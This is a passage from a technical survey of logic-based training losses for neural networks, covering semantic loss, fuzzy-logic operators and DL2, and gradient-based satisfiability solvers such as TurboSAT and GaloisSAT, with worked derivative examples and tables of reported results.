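Yang, Ishay and Lee used this loss to train a recurrent transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each cell using a weighted mixture of information from all the others. They trained it on 4,000 solved puzzles, with and without the count loss and extra unsolved puzzles. In the harder version the printed digits are handwritten images without labels. The shares of test puzzles solved were:

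| Training data | Text puzzles | Image puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 solved, labels only | 62.0% | 44.0% |
| 4,000 solved, with constraint loss | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| The same and 4,000 unsolved | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| The same and 8,000 unsolved | 73.3% | 64.4% |

This confirms, on a different type of network, that a straight-through constraint loss can partly replace labels. But the gains shrank as the number of unsolved puzzles grew, and Yang, Ishay and Lee warn that adding more can lower accuracy if the constraint loss keeps its full weight, because its gradient may override the gradient from the labels.

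The choice of network mattered more than the constraint loss. On the 4 × 4 shortest-path task, an ordinary network trained on labels alone found 23.0% of the shortest paths, while the recurrent transformer trained the same way found 83.5%. Adding the constraint loss raised the transformer's result to 91.0%, though the loss used some information from the labels, including which points the path passes through.

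### Later comparisons and alternatives

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision*, used matrices of rules on most of the same tasks as CL-STE but kept the soft values instead of binarising them. Their "or" adds up values and caps the total at 1. For single-digit addition they report 97.7%, close to CL-STE's result. On the task with five images per set, they reached 86.3% with rules written as implications and 69.5% when they added the same knowledge as constraints. CL-STE had reached 95.0% on this task in 2022.

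Takemura and Inoue did not run CL-STE themselves, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Their method took 11.6 seconds on this task, and CL-STE took 49 seconds. These times are even harder to compare because NeurASP, which both groups timed on single-digit addition, ran more than three times faster on Takemura and Inoue's computer.

CL-STE remains a standard baseline among logic-based losses. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) uses it to represent that family in its Sudoku experiments and describes it as standing out in both accuracy and speed. The paper's own method instead uses symbolic reasoning to correct the network's output.

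Much of the later work has moved the rules out of the loss in this way. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) learns the rules of Sudoku from examples and gives them to a solver, which can also correct misread digits that conflict with the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) recovered all the Sudoku rules exactly, and its solver then completed every puzzle whose digits the network had read correctly. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) compared putting rules in the loss with building them into the network's computation. On digit addition, rules in the loss improved only slightly on a network without rules, while built-in rules gave the highest accuracy. Built-in rules also did better at judging whether 4 × 4 Sudoku grids of digit images were valid.

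*Casper* reports large gains from correcting a network's outputs to satisfy a constraint. In a digit-sum task of size 16, the network classified 98.8% of the digits correctly, but its predicted sum matched the digits it predicted in only 4.3% of cases. Projecting the outputs onto the constraint raised this agreement to 100% and the share of correct sums to 84.0%. Using the projection during training as well raised the share of correct sums only to 85.8%, so nearly all of the benefit came from enforcing the constraint at inference.

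The position paper *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues from Sudoku that systems with hard rules should rely on symbolic methods to enforce them. Neural solvers are very accurate on puzzles like those they trained on, but they keep breaking rules on other kinds of puzzle, even when their confidence scores are high. Checking a finished board against the rules takes little compute.

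## The same loss used to solve satisfiability problems

A trained network may still violate a constraint because of the gradient, the network or the data. Removing the network isolates the gradient's effect. Each atom gets its own trainable score, and gradient descent searches for an assignment that satisfies one fixed set of clauses. This is the satisfiability problem (SAT), so the results can be compared with those of conventional solvers, which have been developed for decades.

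### The search loop

Most gradient-based solvers follow some version of this loop:

```
for many starts at once:
    z = random scores, one per atom      # initialise
    repeat:
        v = truth assignment from z      # binarise
        stop if v violates no clause     # count
        z = z - step * gradient          # update
        if stuck: perturb or redraw z    # restart
```

Restarts are necessary because descent can end in a local minimum of the soft count or, with the masked gradient, in a cycle. In MatSat, Sato and Kojima restart by averaging each atom's current value with a random number, which keeps some of the progress.

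Descents from different starting points all use the same clauses, so a graphics processor (GPU) can update thousands of them together. *Accelerated Fourier SAT* (Christopher and Gretton, 2026) runs a batch of descents in lockstep, and those that finish early idle until the rest are done. The descents do not communicate, so the number of searches per second grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. On a single GPU, larger batches increased throughput only until the search used between 0.1% and 1% of the memory, probably because larger batches no longer fit in the fast cache.

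### MatSat and torchmSAT

MatSat (2021) gives each clause a loss of 1 minus the sum of its literals' truth values, or zero if the sum exceeds 1. Another term penalises fractional truth values. Near a 0/1 assignment, the clause part of the gradient has the same form as the masked gradient, c₂ − c₁.

MatSat did well on random problems but badly on structured ones. On ten random problems designed to be hard for local search, it averaged 698 seconds and was the fastest of ten solvers, while five conventional solvers solved none of them within 5,000 seconds. On 100 graph-colouring problems, MatSat took 680 seconds in total, while the conventional solver MiniSat took 0.21 seconds. Giving more weight to clauses with frequently occurring atoms reduced MatSat's time to 82 seconds.

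Hosny and Reda (2024), in *torchmSAT*, consider problems in which no assignment satisfies every clause and the aim is to violate as few as possible. Their loss covers only the clauses violated at the current assignment. torchmSAT found better assignments than RC2 and FM, two solvers that begin by proving that the clauses conflict and often ran out of time doing so. LSU, which improves a rough first solution, did better still. After ten minutes, torchmSAT's assignments violated an average of 47 more clauses than LSU's on one family of problems and 11,777 more on another. torchmSAT also cannot recognise an optimal assignment unless that assignment violates no clauses.

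### TurboSAT

TurboSAT and GaloisSAT use gradients to make a first guess and a conventional solver to finish the search. The conventional solver sets an atom to true or false, works out which literals the clauses then force, and repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of assignments that caused it, then backtracks. CaDiCaL and Kissat are leading solvers of this kind.

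In TurboSAT, Dai and colleagues store the clauses in a matrix P, with one row per clause and one column per literal. A second matrix, A, has one column for each candidate assignment. The product PA gives the number of true literals in each clause under each candidate, and a zero marks a violated clause. An identity straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the binarisation of A.

The loss is based on the smallest number of true literals in any clause, which must be at least 1 in a solution. Since a minimum is not smooth, Dai and colleagues maximise a weighted average that approximates it:

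$$S = \frac{\sum_j R_j e^{-\tau R_j}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau R_j}}$$

Here Rⱼ is the number of true literals in clause j, and a larger τ brings S closer to the minimum. The derivative of S with respect to Rⱼ is

$$w_j\,\big(1 + \tau(S - R_j)\big)$$

where wⱼ is the clause's share of the sum of exponentials. Violated clauses have the largest shares, so the formula works like a soft mask. But the derivative turns negative when Rⱼ exceeds S + 1/τ. The loss then pushes the literals of a well-satisfied clause towards false, which the violation count never does.

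TurboSAT takes candidates from the GPU once they satisfy more than 99% of the clauses. In a benchmark with 393,322 clauses, such a candidate can still violate more than 3,900. From each candidate, TurboSAT keeps only the values of the atoms with the smallest gradients, 0.01% of the total but at least 20. A separate processor thread then runs CaDiCaL with those values fixed. A small gradient is weak evidence that an atom's value is right, because an atom in no violated clause has a small gradient whether or not any solution gives it that value.

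Dai and colleagues tested TurboSAT on the 179 satisfiable problems from the 2024 SAT Competition. It solved 165 within 5,000 seconds, 22 more than CaDiCaL alone. The average speed-up was 27-fold, and the largest they list was 258-fold, on a problem with 550 atoms. The time spent in the gradient phase and in CaDiCaL varied widely between problems. On a colouring problem with 8.5 million clauses, the gradient phase took 47 seconds and CaDiCaL then finished in 4. CaDiCaL alone had failed to solve that problem in two hours. On a cryptographic problem, the gradient phase took 5 seconds and CaDiCaL took another 2,913.

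### GaloisSAT

Kim and colleagues use straight-through Gumbel-softmax in GaloisSAT and maximise the number of satisfied clauses. They reject using the product of the clauses' truth values, a more literal translation of "all clauses hold", because one violated clause makes the product zero and, they argue, removes the gradient. Removing the gradient actually takes at least two violated clauses. If only one fails, its derivative is multiplied by the values of the others, which are all 1, but if two or more fail, every term in the gradient contains a zero. A random assignment violates about an eighth of all three-literal clauses, so on a large problem the product would almost never give a starting gradient.

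Long clauses also weaken the gradient. At outputs of 0.5, the average gradient on a literal is 1/4 in a three-literal clause but 1/512 in a ten-literal one. Kim and colleagues therefore split long clauses by adding atoms. For example, adding t splits (p, or q, or r, or s) into (p, or q, or t) and (not t, or r, or s). Kyrillidis and colleagues instead give long clauses larger weights.

GaloisSAT trains from 3,000 starting points and selects one, but Kim and colleagues describe it inconsistently, as the one with the lowest loss and as the one with the highest. GaloisSAT then adds fresh noise to the selected start's scores 100 times to produce 100 assignments. The solver fixes the highest-confidence 0.05% of atoms in each assignment and runs the 100 resulting problems on separate threads until one succeeds.

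The table gives Kim and colleagues' comparison on the same 179 problems. The penalised time is the average running time, counting each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds.

| Solver | Threads | Solved | Penalised time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 1 | 148 | 2,077 |
| TurboSAT with CaDiCaL | up to 141 | 165 | 972 |
| GaloisSAT with CaDiCaL | 100 | 174 | 458 |
| Kissat | 1 | 157 | 1,471 |
| GaloisSAT with Kissat | 100 | 179 | 175 |

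By this measure, GaloisSAT was 8.4 times faster than Kissat and 4.5 times faster than CaDiCaL. The GPU phase averaged 54 seconds on two A100 processors, so it did not help on easy problems. More starts did not reliably help. With CaDiCaL, GaloisSAT solved 176 problems from 1,000 starts and 174 from 3,000.

### How much of the speed-up comes from the gradient

Both hybrids ran about 100 or more solver threads, while the conventional solver ran one. Running many different attempts and stopping at the first success is effective even if the guesses are poor.

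Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that this effect is large. When they ran Kissat on all 17,900 partial assignments, 78.6% led to a solution, 15.4% timed out, and 5.6% contradicted every solution. Without a guess, Kissat solved 87.7% of the problems, so an average guess made success less likely. Part of the difference may be because 100 threads competed for 32 processor cores. Dai and colleagues argue that fixing random atoms would bring minimal benefit, but they report no test of this.

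The evidence that the gradient helps is better on unsatisfiable problems. GaloisSAT picks the seven atoms whose values are least certain, tries each of their 128 combinations on a separate thread, and reports that no solution exists if every thread proves its own case impossible. With Kissat it handled 178 of 214 problems, compared with 167 for Kissat alone. When Kim and colleagues chose the seven atoms arbitrarily, splitting the problem was worse than not splitting it, so the trained scores contained useful information. Still, using 128 threads improved penalised time only 1.29-fold.

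Gradient search without a conventional solver works well when solutions are plentiful. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026), in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation*, looked for inputs that make a circuit produce a chosen output. For common outputs, the gradient-based program Demotic found about a million different solutions per second. For rare outputs, it found fewer than three per second on two circuits and none on five others. Their GPU program, which sets atoms at random and deduces the consequences, found more than two million per second in both cases. Demotic relaxes the circuit instead of counting violated clauses, but any method that rounds soft values has the same difficulty when few of the rounded assignments are solutions.

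### Gradient domination and clause weights

Adding up clause losses relies on their gradients being of comparable size. When they are not, a few clauses determine the direction of every step, which is called gradient domination. With true-or-false atoms, the gradient of a single clause's loss with respect to an atom never exceeds 1 in size, so domination comes from clause lengths or from many clauses acting together, as with the satisfied clauses in Sudoku. Gradients from numerical constraints have no such limit.

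*Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (Zhang, 2026) deals with constraints on floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers use. Its solver, GradSAT, measures how badly each comparison fails, for instance by squaring the difference between two sides that should be equal. It then multiplies these values within each clause and adds the products across clauses, as in the soft violation count.

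For example, the constraints y = x³ and x + y = 2 have the solution x = y = 1. At x = 10 and y = 0, the first constraint contributes 600,000 to the derivative of the loss with respect to x, and the second contributes 16. The second constraint therefore has almost no effect on the combined gradient.

GradSAT gives each clause a weight and adjusts the weights during the search by a method called GradNorm, which comes from training networks on several tasks at once. Let Gⱼ be the size of clause j's weighted gradient and Ḡ the average size over all clauses. Let rⱼ be the fraction of the clause's initial loss that remains, divided by the average of that fraction over all clauses. The weights move so that

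$$G_j \;\to\; \bar G \, r_j^{\,\alpha}$$

and are then rescaled to keep their sum constant. With α = 0, all clauses get gradients of equal size. In the example, this would require weights of about 0.00008 and 1.99992. A positive α gives more influence to clauses that have made less progress, and Zhang recommends values between 0.5 and 1.5.

On 49 large problems, GradSAT found solutions to 24 of the 26 satisfiable ones, the same number as its predecessor, StageSAT. Its mean time was 105 seconds, compared with 208 for StageSAT. The reweighting may account for little of this gain, because GradSAT also moved the search to a GPU and Zhang does not test the reweighting separately. GradSAT is also a hybrid, since it uses StageSAT's final search, which moves each number by the smallest steps the computer can represent. It needs this step because a loss close to zero does not prove that a solution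 is near. *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (Zhang, Fu and Ravindran, 2026) gives the example of a solver that accepts a number near zero when the constraint requires it to be positive and at most 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

Clause weights can also free a search from a local minimum. *Rethinking the Soft Conflict Pseudo Boolean Constraint on MaxSAT Local Search Solvers* (2024) describes the standard technique, which dates from the 1990s. When no flip helps, the solver raises the weights of the violated clauses. In the earlier example with seven clauses on p, q and r, descent gets stuck with all three atoms false because flipping any one breaks two clauses and repairs only one. If the violated clause has weight w, each derivative is 2 − w instead of +1. Any weight above 2 makes the derivatives negative, so descent moves the atoms toward true and reaches the solution.

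Several gradient-based solvers use this idea. An earlier, unrelated solver also called GradSAT, described in *On Continuous Local BDD-Based Search for Hybrid SAT Solving* (2020), multiplies the weights of violated constraints and continues the search from the same point. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) bases the weights on how often each clause has been violated, with recent violations counting most.

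### From one problem to many examples

Gradient search alone cannot prove that no solution exists. A search that never reaches zero violations may only have started in the wrong places, and Christopher and Gretton point out that a proof would require certifying the global minimum. GradSAT labels such cases as guesses, none of which contradicted an exact solver. GaloisSAT's proofs that no solution exists come entirely from the conventional solver.

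Some of the solvers' methods also work for training networks. Adding the clause terms instead of multiplying them preserves a gradient when several clauses fail, and weighting the clauses can compensate for differences in their length or scale. However, a single weight per rule, shared across the data, does little for an example that keeps violating a rule most other examples satisfy.

Restarts carry over less well to network training. A solver can discard thousands of failed starts and keep one success, but a network uses the same weights for all its examples, and restarting means training it again. Because the weights are shared, correcting the output for one example also changes the outputs for others. This can undo earlier progress, but it can also change the output for an example whose own gradient is zero.

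A network can learn to carry out the search itself. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained graph networks on satisfiability problems and found that they behave much like a gradient-based solver. Training adjusts the shared weights in an outer loop, and repeated message passing improves the truth values for each new problem in an inner loop. Running more rounds of message passing on a hard problem is therefore partly like giving a solver more search steps.

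A solver may return any assignment that satisfies the clauses, but a network that reads digits or traffic lights has to return the one that matches its input. The clause gradient does not distinguish that assignment from the others that satisfy the clauses.

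## Scoring constraints by probability, fuzzy logic and real-valued logic

The soft violation count adds up each clause's probability of failing. Other losses score the constraint as a whole, or replace "and" and "or" with different operations. These losses divide the correction among the atoms differently.

### Semantic loss

The loss that Xu and colleagues introduced, semantic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole constraint holds when each atom is independently true with probability x:

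$$L = -\log \sum_{v \text{ satisfies}} \; \prod_{i:\,v_i=1} x_i \prod_{i:\,v_i=0} (1-x_i)$$

The sum runs over every satisfying assignment v. In the running example, with outputs (0.3, 0.1, 0.9), the four satisfying assignments in which a is false have a total probability of 0.7. The only other satisfying assignment, (1, 1, 1), has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. The total is 0.727, so the loss is 0.32.

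The two clauses never fail together, so the semantic loss equals −log(1 − U), where U is the soft violation count. Its gradient is the gradient of U divided by 1 − U, which is 0.727 here. This gives 1.25 for a, −0.37 for b and −0.04 for c. Because the divisor is the same for all three, both losses change the outputs in the same proportions.

The division matters more when the constraint is far from satisfied. If a is known to be true, the probability of satisfaction is bc = 0.09, and dividing by 0.09 makes every derivative 11 times larger. The derivatives with respect to the scores are −0.9 for b and −0.1 for c, compared with −0.081 and −0.009 for the soft count. These are exactly the derivatives cross-entropy would give if b and c were labelled 1, because (1, 1, 1) is the only solution with a true. If b were 0.01, the derivative for its score would be −0.99, so a confident mistake still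 gets a strong correction.

This resemblance to cross-entropy holds for every constraint. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, express the derivative of the log-probability as an average over satisfying assignments. Multiplying by the derivative of the sigmoid and changing the sign gives the loss's derivative with respect to an atom's score:

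$$x_i - P(\text{atom } i \text{ is true} \mid \text{the constraint holds})$$

The derivative of cross-entropy is the output minus the label. Semantic loss replaces the label with a target computed from the network's own outputs after ruling out the forbidden assignments. Suppose exactly one of p and q must be true and the outputs are 0.6 and 0.4. The targets are then 0.69 and 0.31, so training raises the output for p and lowers the output for q.

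### Wording and meaning

The derivatives of the soft count and semantic loss are in different proportions when two clauses can fail together. Take the clauses (p or q) and (p or r), with every output at 0.5. Both clauses fail if all three atoms are false, and the soft count includes that case twice. The constraint holds with probability p + (1 − p)qr = 0.625. The derivatives of semantic loss are −1.2 for p and −0.4 for q, a ratio of 3 to 1. Those of the soft count are −1 and −0.5, a ratio of 2 to 1.

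The soft count's ratio also changes with the wording. All three sets of clauses below have exactly the same satisfying assignments:

| Clauses | Soft count: p | Soft count: q and r | Semantic loss: p | Semantic loss: q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, or q), (p, or r) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The same two and (p, or q, or r) | −1.25 | −0.75 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| (p, or q), (p, or not q, or r) | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

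The clause added in the second row follows from the first two, so it rules out no further assignments, yet it changes the soft count's ratio to 5 to 3. In the third row, the two clauses cannot fail together because one fails only when q is false and the other only when q is true. The soft count therefore equals the probability of failure, and its ratio is 3 to 1, the same as for semantic loss. Semantic loss is the same in every row because it depends only on the constraint's meaning.

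Xu and colleagues derive this property from the axiom that a stricter constraint never has a lower loss. Two equivalent formulas are each at least as strict as the other, so their losses must be equal. They also prove that semantic loss is, up to a constant factor, the only function that satisfies all their axioms. One of those axioms requires the exponential of minus the loss to add up over mutually exclusive formulas, as probabilities do, which makes the result less surprising.

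They tested the loss on two tasks with complicated constraints. One was the shortest-path problem on a 4 × 4 grid, here with a constraint that required the selected edges to form a valid path between the two given points. The other was to predict how a person ranks four types of sushi from their ranking of six others, where the constraint required a valid ranking. The table gives percentages of the test set:

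| Task and training | Constraint satisfied | Whole output correct | Individual labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, labels only | 7.0 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| Path, with semantic loss | 69.9 | 28.5 | 83.1 |
| Ranking, labels only | 2.7 | 1.0 | 75.8 |
| Ranking, with semantic loss | 55.3 | 13.6 | 72.4 |

Semantic loss made valid outputs far more common but slightly reduced accuracy on individual labels. More than half of the valid paths were still wrong, and about three-quarters of the valid rankings did not match the person's own.

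With simple constraints, much of the benefit may come from making the network's predictions more confident rather than from the logic. Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the rule that exactly one digit is correct. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. With a standard penalty for uncertain predictions, which contains no logical rule, it reached 96.3%. However, it is not obvious how to extend that penalty to constraints such as requiring the output to be a valid path.

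### Counting solutions with a circuit

The sum inside semantic loss is the weighted model count, where a model is an assignment that satisfies the constraint and its weight is its probability. Listing every model is impractical for a large constraint; the driving rules, for example, have almost five million.

Xu and colleagues instead compile the constraint into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. They then replace each "and" with multiplication, each "or" with addition and each negated atom with 1 minus the atom's probability. This gives the right probability only if the inputs of every "and" gate have no atoms in common, so that their probabilities multiply, and the inputs of every "or" gate are mutually exclusive, so that their probabilities add.

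For example, the clauses (p, or q) and (p, or r) are together equivalent to "p, or both q and r". Translating this directly gives p + qr, which is 0.75 when every output is 0.5. This is too high because it counts the assignment (1, 1, 1) twice. The parts of the circuit "p, or (not p, and q, and r)" are mutually exclusive, so it gives the correct value, p + (1 − p)qr = 0.625. For the running example, a suitable circuit is "not a, or (a, and b, and c)", which gives 0.7 + 0.027 = 0.727.

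One pass up the circuit computes the probability, and one pass down computes every derivative. Each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The compiler builds the circuit once, before training, and the same circuit works for every example. For "exactly one of n classes", compilation reduces the work from order n² to order n. For some other constraints, the only suitable circuits a compiler can find are too large to use.

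### The cost of exactness

Maene and colleagues show that the gradient is as hard to compute as the probability. By the multilinear argument used for the soft count, the derivative of the probability with respect to an atom is the probability of satisfaction with the atom true, minus the probability with it false, so any method for computing probabilities also gives derivatives. Conversely, the probability can be computed as a derivative, because if a new atom t is added to the constraint with "and", the derivative with respect to t equals the original probability.

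Computing the exact gradient is therefore #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a satisfiability problem. Even approximating it is NP-hard if the error relative to the true derivative must be small with high probability. Guaranteeing a small squared error would be easier but of little use, because an estimator that always returns zero achieves this whenever the true gradient is tiny.

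The obvious approximation is to sample random assignments and check which ones satisfy the constraint. The number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of satisfaction. If every output of a driving model is 0.5, only one assignment in about 440,000 satisfies the rules. When Maene and colleagues ran REINFORCE on these rules with outputs near 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the estimated gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.006 with the true one. (This measure is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.)

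Sampling becomes practical once the network is confident about one solution. In an experiment that used exact gradients to train a network to add four-digit numbers, the sampled gradient became a faithful estimate after about 700 training steps. But a network that relied on sampling from the start would first have to become that confident. Maene and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, almost every atom must already lean towards its correct value, and that the share allowed to be wrong shrinks as the number of atoms grows.

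The paper's estimator, WeightME, samples only satisfying assignments, in proportion to their probabilities. To estimate the derivative for an atom with probability x, it gives each sample a value of 1/x if the atom is true and −1/(1 − x) if it is false, then averages these values. In the running example with a known to be true, every sample is (1, 1, 1), so a single sample gives the exact derivatives of the log-probability, 10 for b and 1.11 for c.

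The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the size of the formula, as long as the atom's output differs from its target by some minimum amount. Drawing the samples is harder, because known methods with guarantees make repeated calls to a satisfiability solver. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of atoms, and each call can be slow. In their experiments, Maene and colleagues used a faster sampler that passes statistical tests but has no such guarantee. With 100 samples, it reached a cosine similarity of 0.955 on the driving rules and between 0.72 and 0.82 on harder problems from model-counting competitions.

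Another approach is to stop compiling early and use the unfinished circuit. A circuit that contains only some of the satisfying assignments gives a lower bound on the probability, but the gradient of that bound can point the wrong way. For the clauses (p or q) and (p or r), suppose the compiler has found only the solutions in which p is false. The lower bound is (1 − p)qr, and its derivative with respect to p is −0.25 when every output is 0.5. Training on this bound would lower p, although the derivative of the true probability is +0.75.

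LUBAC, described in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), builds a second circuit from the violating assignments found so far, which gives an upper bound on the probability of satisfaction. Suppose the compiler has found that the constraint fails when p and q are both false. Together, the two circuits put the probability of satisfaction between 0 and 1 if p is true, and between 0.25 and 0.5 if p is false. The derivative for p must then be between −0.5 and 0.75. The midpoint, 0.125, has the same sign as the true derivative but is much too small.

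*Rule Induction and Approximate Symbolic Guidance in Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Dierckx, 2026) proves bounds on the gradient error for this method. If the circuits are far from complete, these bounds can still allow a gradient that points in the wrong direction. AIhub reported tests on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, not neural networks. Using both circuits gave steadier results than using one, though a single circuit sometimes generalised better.

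### The dispute over independent outputs

Semantic loss usually treats the atoms as independent given the input, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. The standard example is the traffic-light rule. If the network outputs probabilities r and g that the red and green lamps are on, the loss is −log(1 − rg), which is zero only if r or g is zero. Suppose a blurred photo shows that one lamp is on but not which one. The outputs that reflect this uncertainty are 0.5 and 0.5, but as independent probabilities they give a 25% chance that both lamps are on, and the loss is 0.29. The network can reduce the loss to zero only by outputting 0 for one of the lamps, even though the photo doesn't show which one is off.

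In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues prove that every constraint has this effect to some degree. Independent outputs reach zero loss exactly when the outputs that equal 0 or 1 guarantee the constraint, whatever values the others take. More restrictive constraints require more outputs to equal 0 or 1.

They also show that the solutions are often disconnected. If exactly one of p and q must be true, the loss is zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every path between them passes through higher loss. Similarly, in digit addition, a network that reads a 1 and a 4 as a 2 and a 3 gets the right sum and zero loss, so the constraint gives it no way to move gradually to the correct reading. The loss is convex in the outputs only if the constraint fixes some atoms and leaves the others free, which amounts to labelling the fixed atoms.

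A network that gives each assignment its own probability avoids both problems in principle, but it needs 2^n outputs for n atoms. When van Krieken and colleagues trained a four-way softmax on the traffic-light rule, the results still tended towards certainty. Averaging two independent sets of outputs is enough to connect the solutions, but representing every possible uncertainty can take exponentially many sets.

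Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that the problem comes from an incomplete loss. They gave each lamp its own network and included inputs that break the rule in the training data, with a loss of −log(rg) for those inputs. The networks learned to recognise both lamps almost perfectly. When they removed the rule-breaking examples, the networks predicted that both lamps were off for every input, even when both were on. They conclude that leaving out such examples causes the overconfidence and departs from the original semantic loss.

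The historical claim is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues' definition has no term for negative examples. The experiment also gives the networks a lot of extra information. An input can break this rule only if both lamps are on, so every negative example effectively labels both lamps. Such examples are not available when the constraint is a specification that every correct output satisfies, as with the driving rules.

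The experiment also does not contradict the theorem, because its images were clear enough for the networks to make predictions with certainty. Independent outputs can learn the answer when the input determines it and the examples distinguish the atoms, but they cannot represent uncertainty about the answer without incurring a penalty when the input leaves it open.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also argue that the theorem does not apply when semantic loss is added to a data loss. The data loss weakens the bias but does not remove it. Suppose identical photos are labelled "red" half the time and "green" the other half. Cross-entropy alone sets both outputs to 0.5. Adding semantic loss with a weight of 1 lowers both to about 0.39, even though each lamp is on half the time.

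Their strongest point is that independent choices can produce dependent atoms. Suppose a network predicts one hidden atom s, and the program defines red as s and green as "not s". An output of 0.5 for s then represents the uncertainty about which lamp is on exactly, and both lamps are never on together. This works in a programming language that can define new atoms, such as DeepProbLog. They accept that with a fixed, finite set of atoms, independent choices cannot represent every distribution.

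### Fuzzy logics and DL2

A faster approach is to translate the formula piece by piece, using one arithmetic operation for "and" and another for "or". This always takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A differentiable logic is a set of such translation rules. Several come from fuzzy logics, which give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. DL2, which Fischer and colleagues designed for neural networks in 2019, instead gives every statement a degree of falsity, which is 0 when the statement is true and has no upper limit.

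| Logic | x and y | x or y | Derivative of "x and y" for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x is the smaller, 0 if it is the larger |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 1 if x + y > 1, 0 if x + y < 1 |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | y |
| DL2 | x + y | xy | 1 |

The soft violation count is the special case of DL2 in which each literal's loss is its degree of falsity. DL2 multiplies these losses within a clause and adds the products across clauses. It has no operation for "not", so a negation has to be moved inwards until it applies to a basic comparison. Constraints in CNF already have this form, since only atoms are negated.

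The next table shows each loss for the running example, where a is known to be true, b = 0.1 and c = 0.9. "Not x" is 1 − x, and the loss for the fuzzy logics is 1 minus the degree of truth. The last two columns give derivatives with respect to the outputs.

| Loss | Value | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft count (DL2) | 0.91 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Semantic loss | 2.41 | −10.0 | −1.11 |
| Product | 0.901 | −0.98 | −0.01 |
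| Gödel | 0.90 | −1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.90 | −1 | 0 |

In Gödel logic, the score depends only on the most true literal in the least true clause, so c gets no gradient. Łukasiewicz logic also gives c no gradient, because the truth values in its clause already add up to more than 1. Product logic gives c a very small gradient. It multiplies the truth values of the two clauses as if they were independent, although both contain b.

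Łukasiewicz logic can also lose its gradient. Its "and" subtracts each clause's shortfall from 1 and stops at zero, where the gradient vanishes. If every output of a driving model is 0.6, each mutual-exclusion clause has a truth value of 0.8 and a shortfall of 0.2. Six such clauses bring the total below zero, and the driving rules contain 214. With softmax outputs and the rule "exactly one", Łukasiewicz logic instead treats every clause as fully true, however uncertain the network is, because the outputs sum to 1 and no two of them exceed 1 together. When Xu and colleagues tried these operators on their digit classifier with two encodings of a rule, one gave a constant value and the other varied by less than 0.01, so neither provided a usable signal.

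Maene and colleagues compared several cheap gradients with the exact gradient of the log-probability. The table gives the average cosine similarity at outputs near 0.5:

| Method | Driving rules | 2021 competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Product logic | 0.918 | 0.643 |
| Gumbel-softmax, 10 samples | 0.897 | 0.584 |
| Straight-through estimator, 10 samples | 0.537 | 0.195 |
| Gödel logic | 0.191 | 0.092 |

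Maene and colleagues did not test the soft violation count, but on the driving rules it should do about as well as product logic. The gradient of product logic points in the same direction as the sum of the clauses' soft-count gradients, each divided by the clause's truth value. Most driving rules have two literals, so when outputs are near 0.5 their truth values are close to 0.75, and the division hardly changes the direction. The result for the straight-through estimator is less informative about clause counts because they scored its sampled assignments with fuzzy operators.

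A roughly correct gradient direction was not enough to solve hard problems. Maene and colleagues ran the approximate methods for up to 10,000 steps on 33 of the easier competition problems, each with fewer than 1,000 atoms. None of the methods reliably made the constraint probable, although exact solvers handle these problems easily. This is consistent with the local minima and cycles that gradient-based satisfiability solvers encounter.

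### Three properties that conflict

Gödel logic ignores all but one of its inputs, which is called shadowing. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) studies shadowing in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for specifying how a system should behave over time. When a robot learns from a score with shadowing, getting closer to meeting one requirement does not raise the score if another requirement is further from being met.

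They proposed that a good "and" should respond to all its inputs, so that increasing any one of them increases the result. They also stated a theorem that no connective with this property satisfies both idempotence ("x and x" equals x) and associativity ("(x and y) and z" equals "x and (y and z)"), which are two basic laws of logic.

Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, report that the original proof fails in their more general framework, and they leave the claim as a conjecture. For a connective that strictly increases with each of its two inputs, however, a short argument settles it. Write f(x, y) for "x and y", take x < y, and let m = f(x, y). By idempotence f(y, y) = y, and since f increases with its first input, m is less than y. Associativity and idempotence then give

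$$f(x, m) = f(x, f(x, y)) = f(f(x, x), y) = f(x, y)$$

The second input has risen from m to y without changing the result, which contradicts responsiveness.

Every logic therefore lacks at least one of these properties. Gödel logic is idempotent and associative but not responsive. Product logic and DL2 are associative and responsive but not idempotent. In product logic "x and x" is x², and in DL2 it is 2x, so repeating a clause changes the soft count. Łukasiewicz logic is associative but neither idempotent nor responsive.

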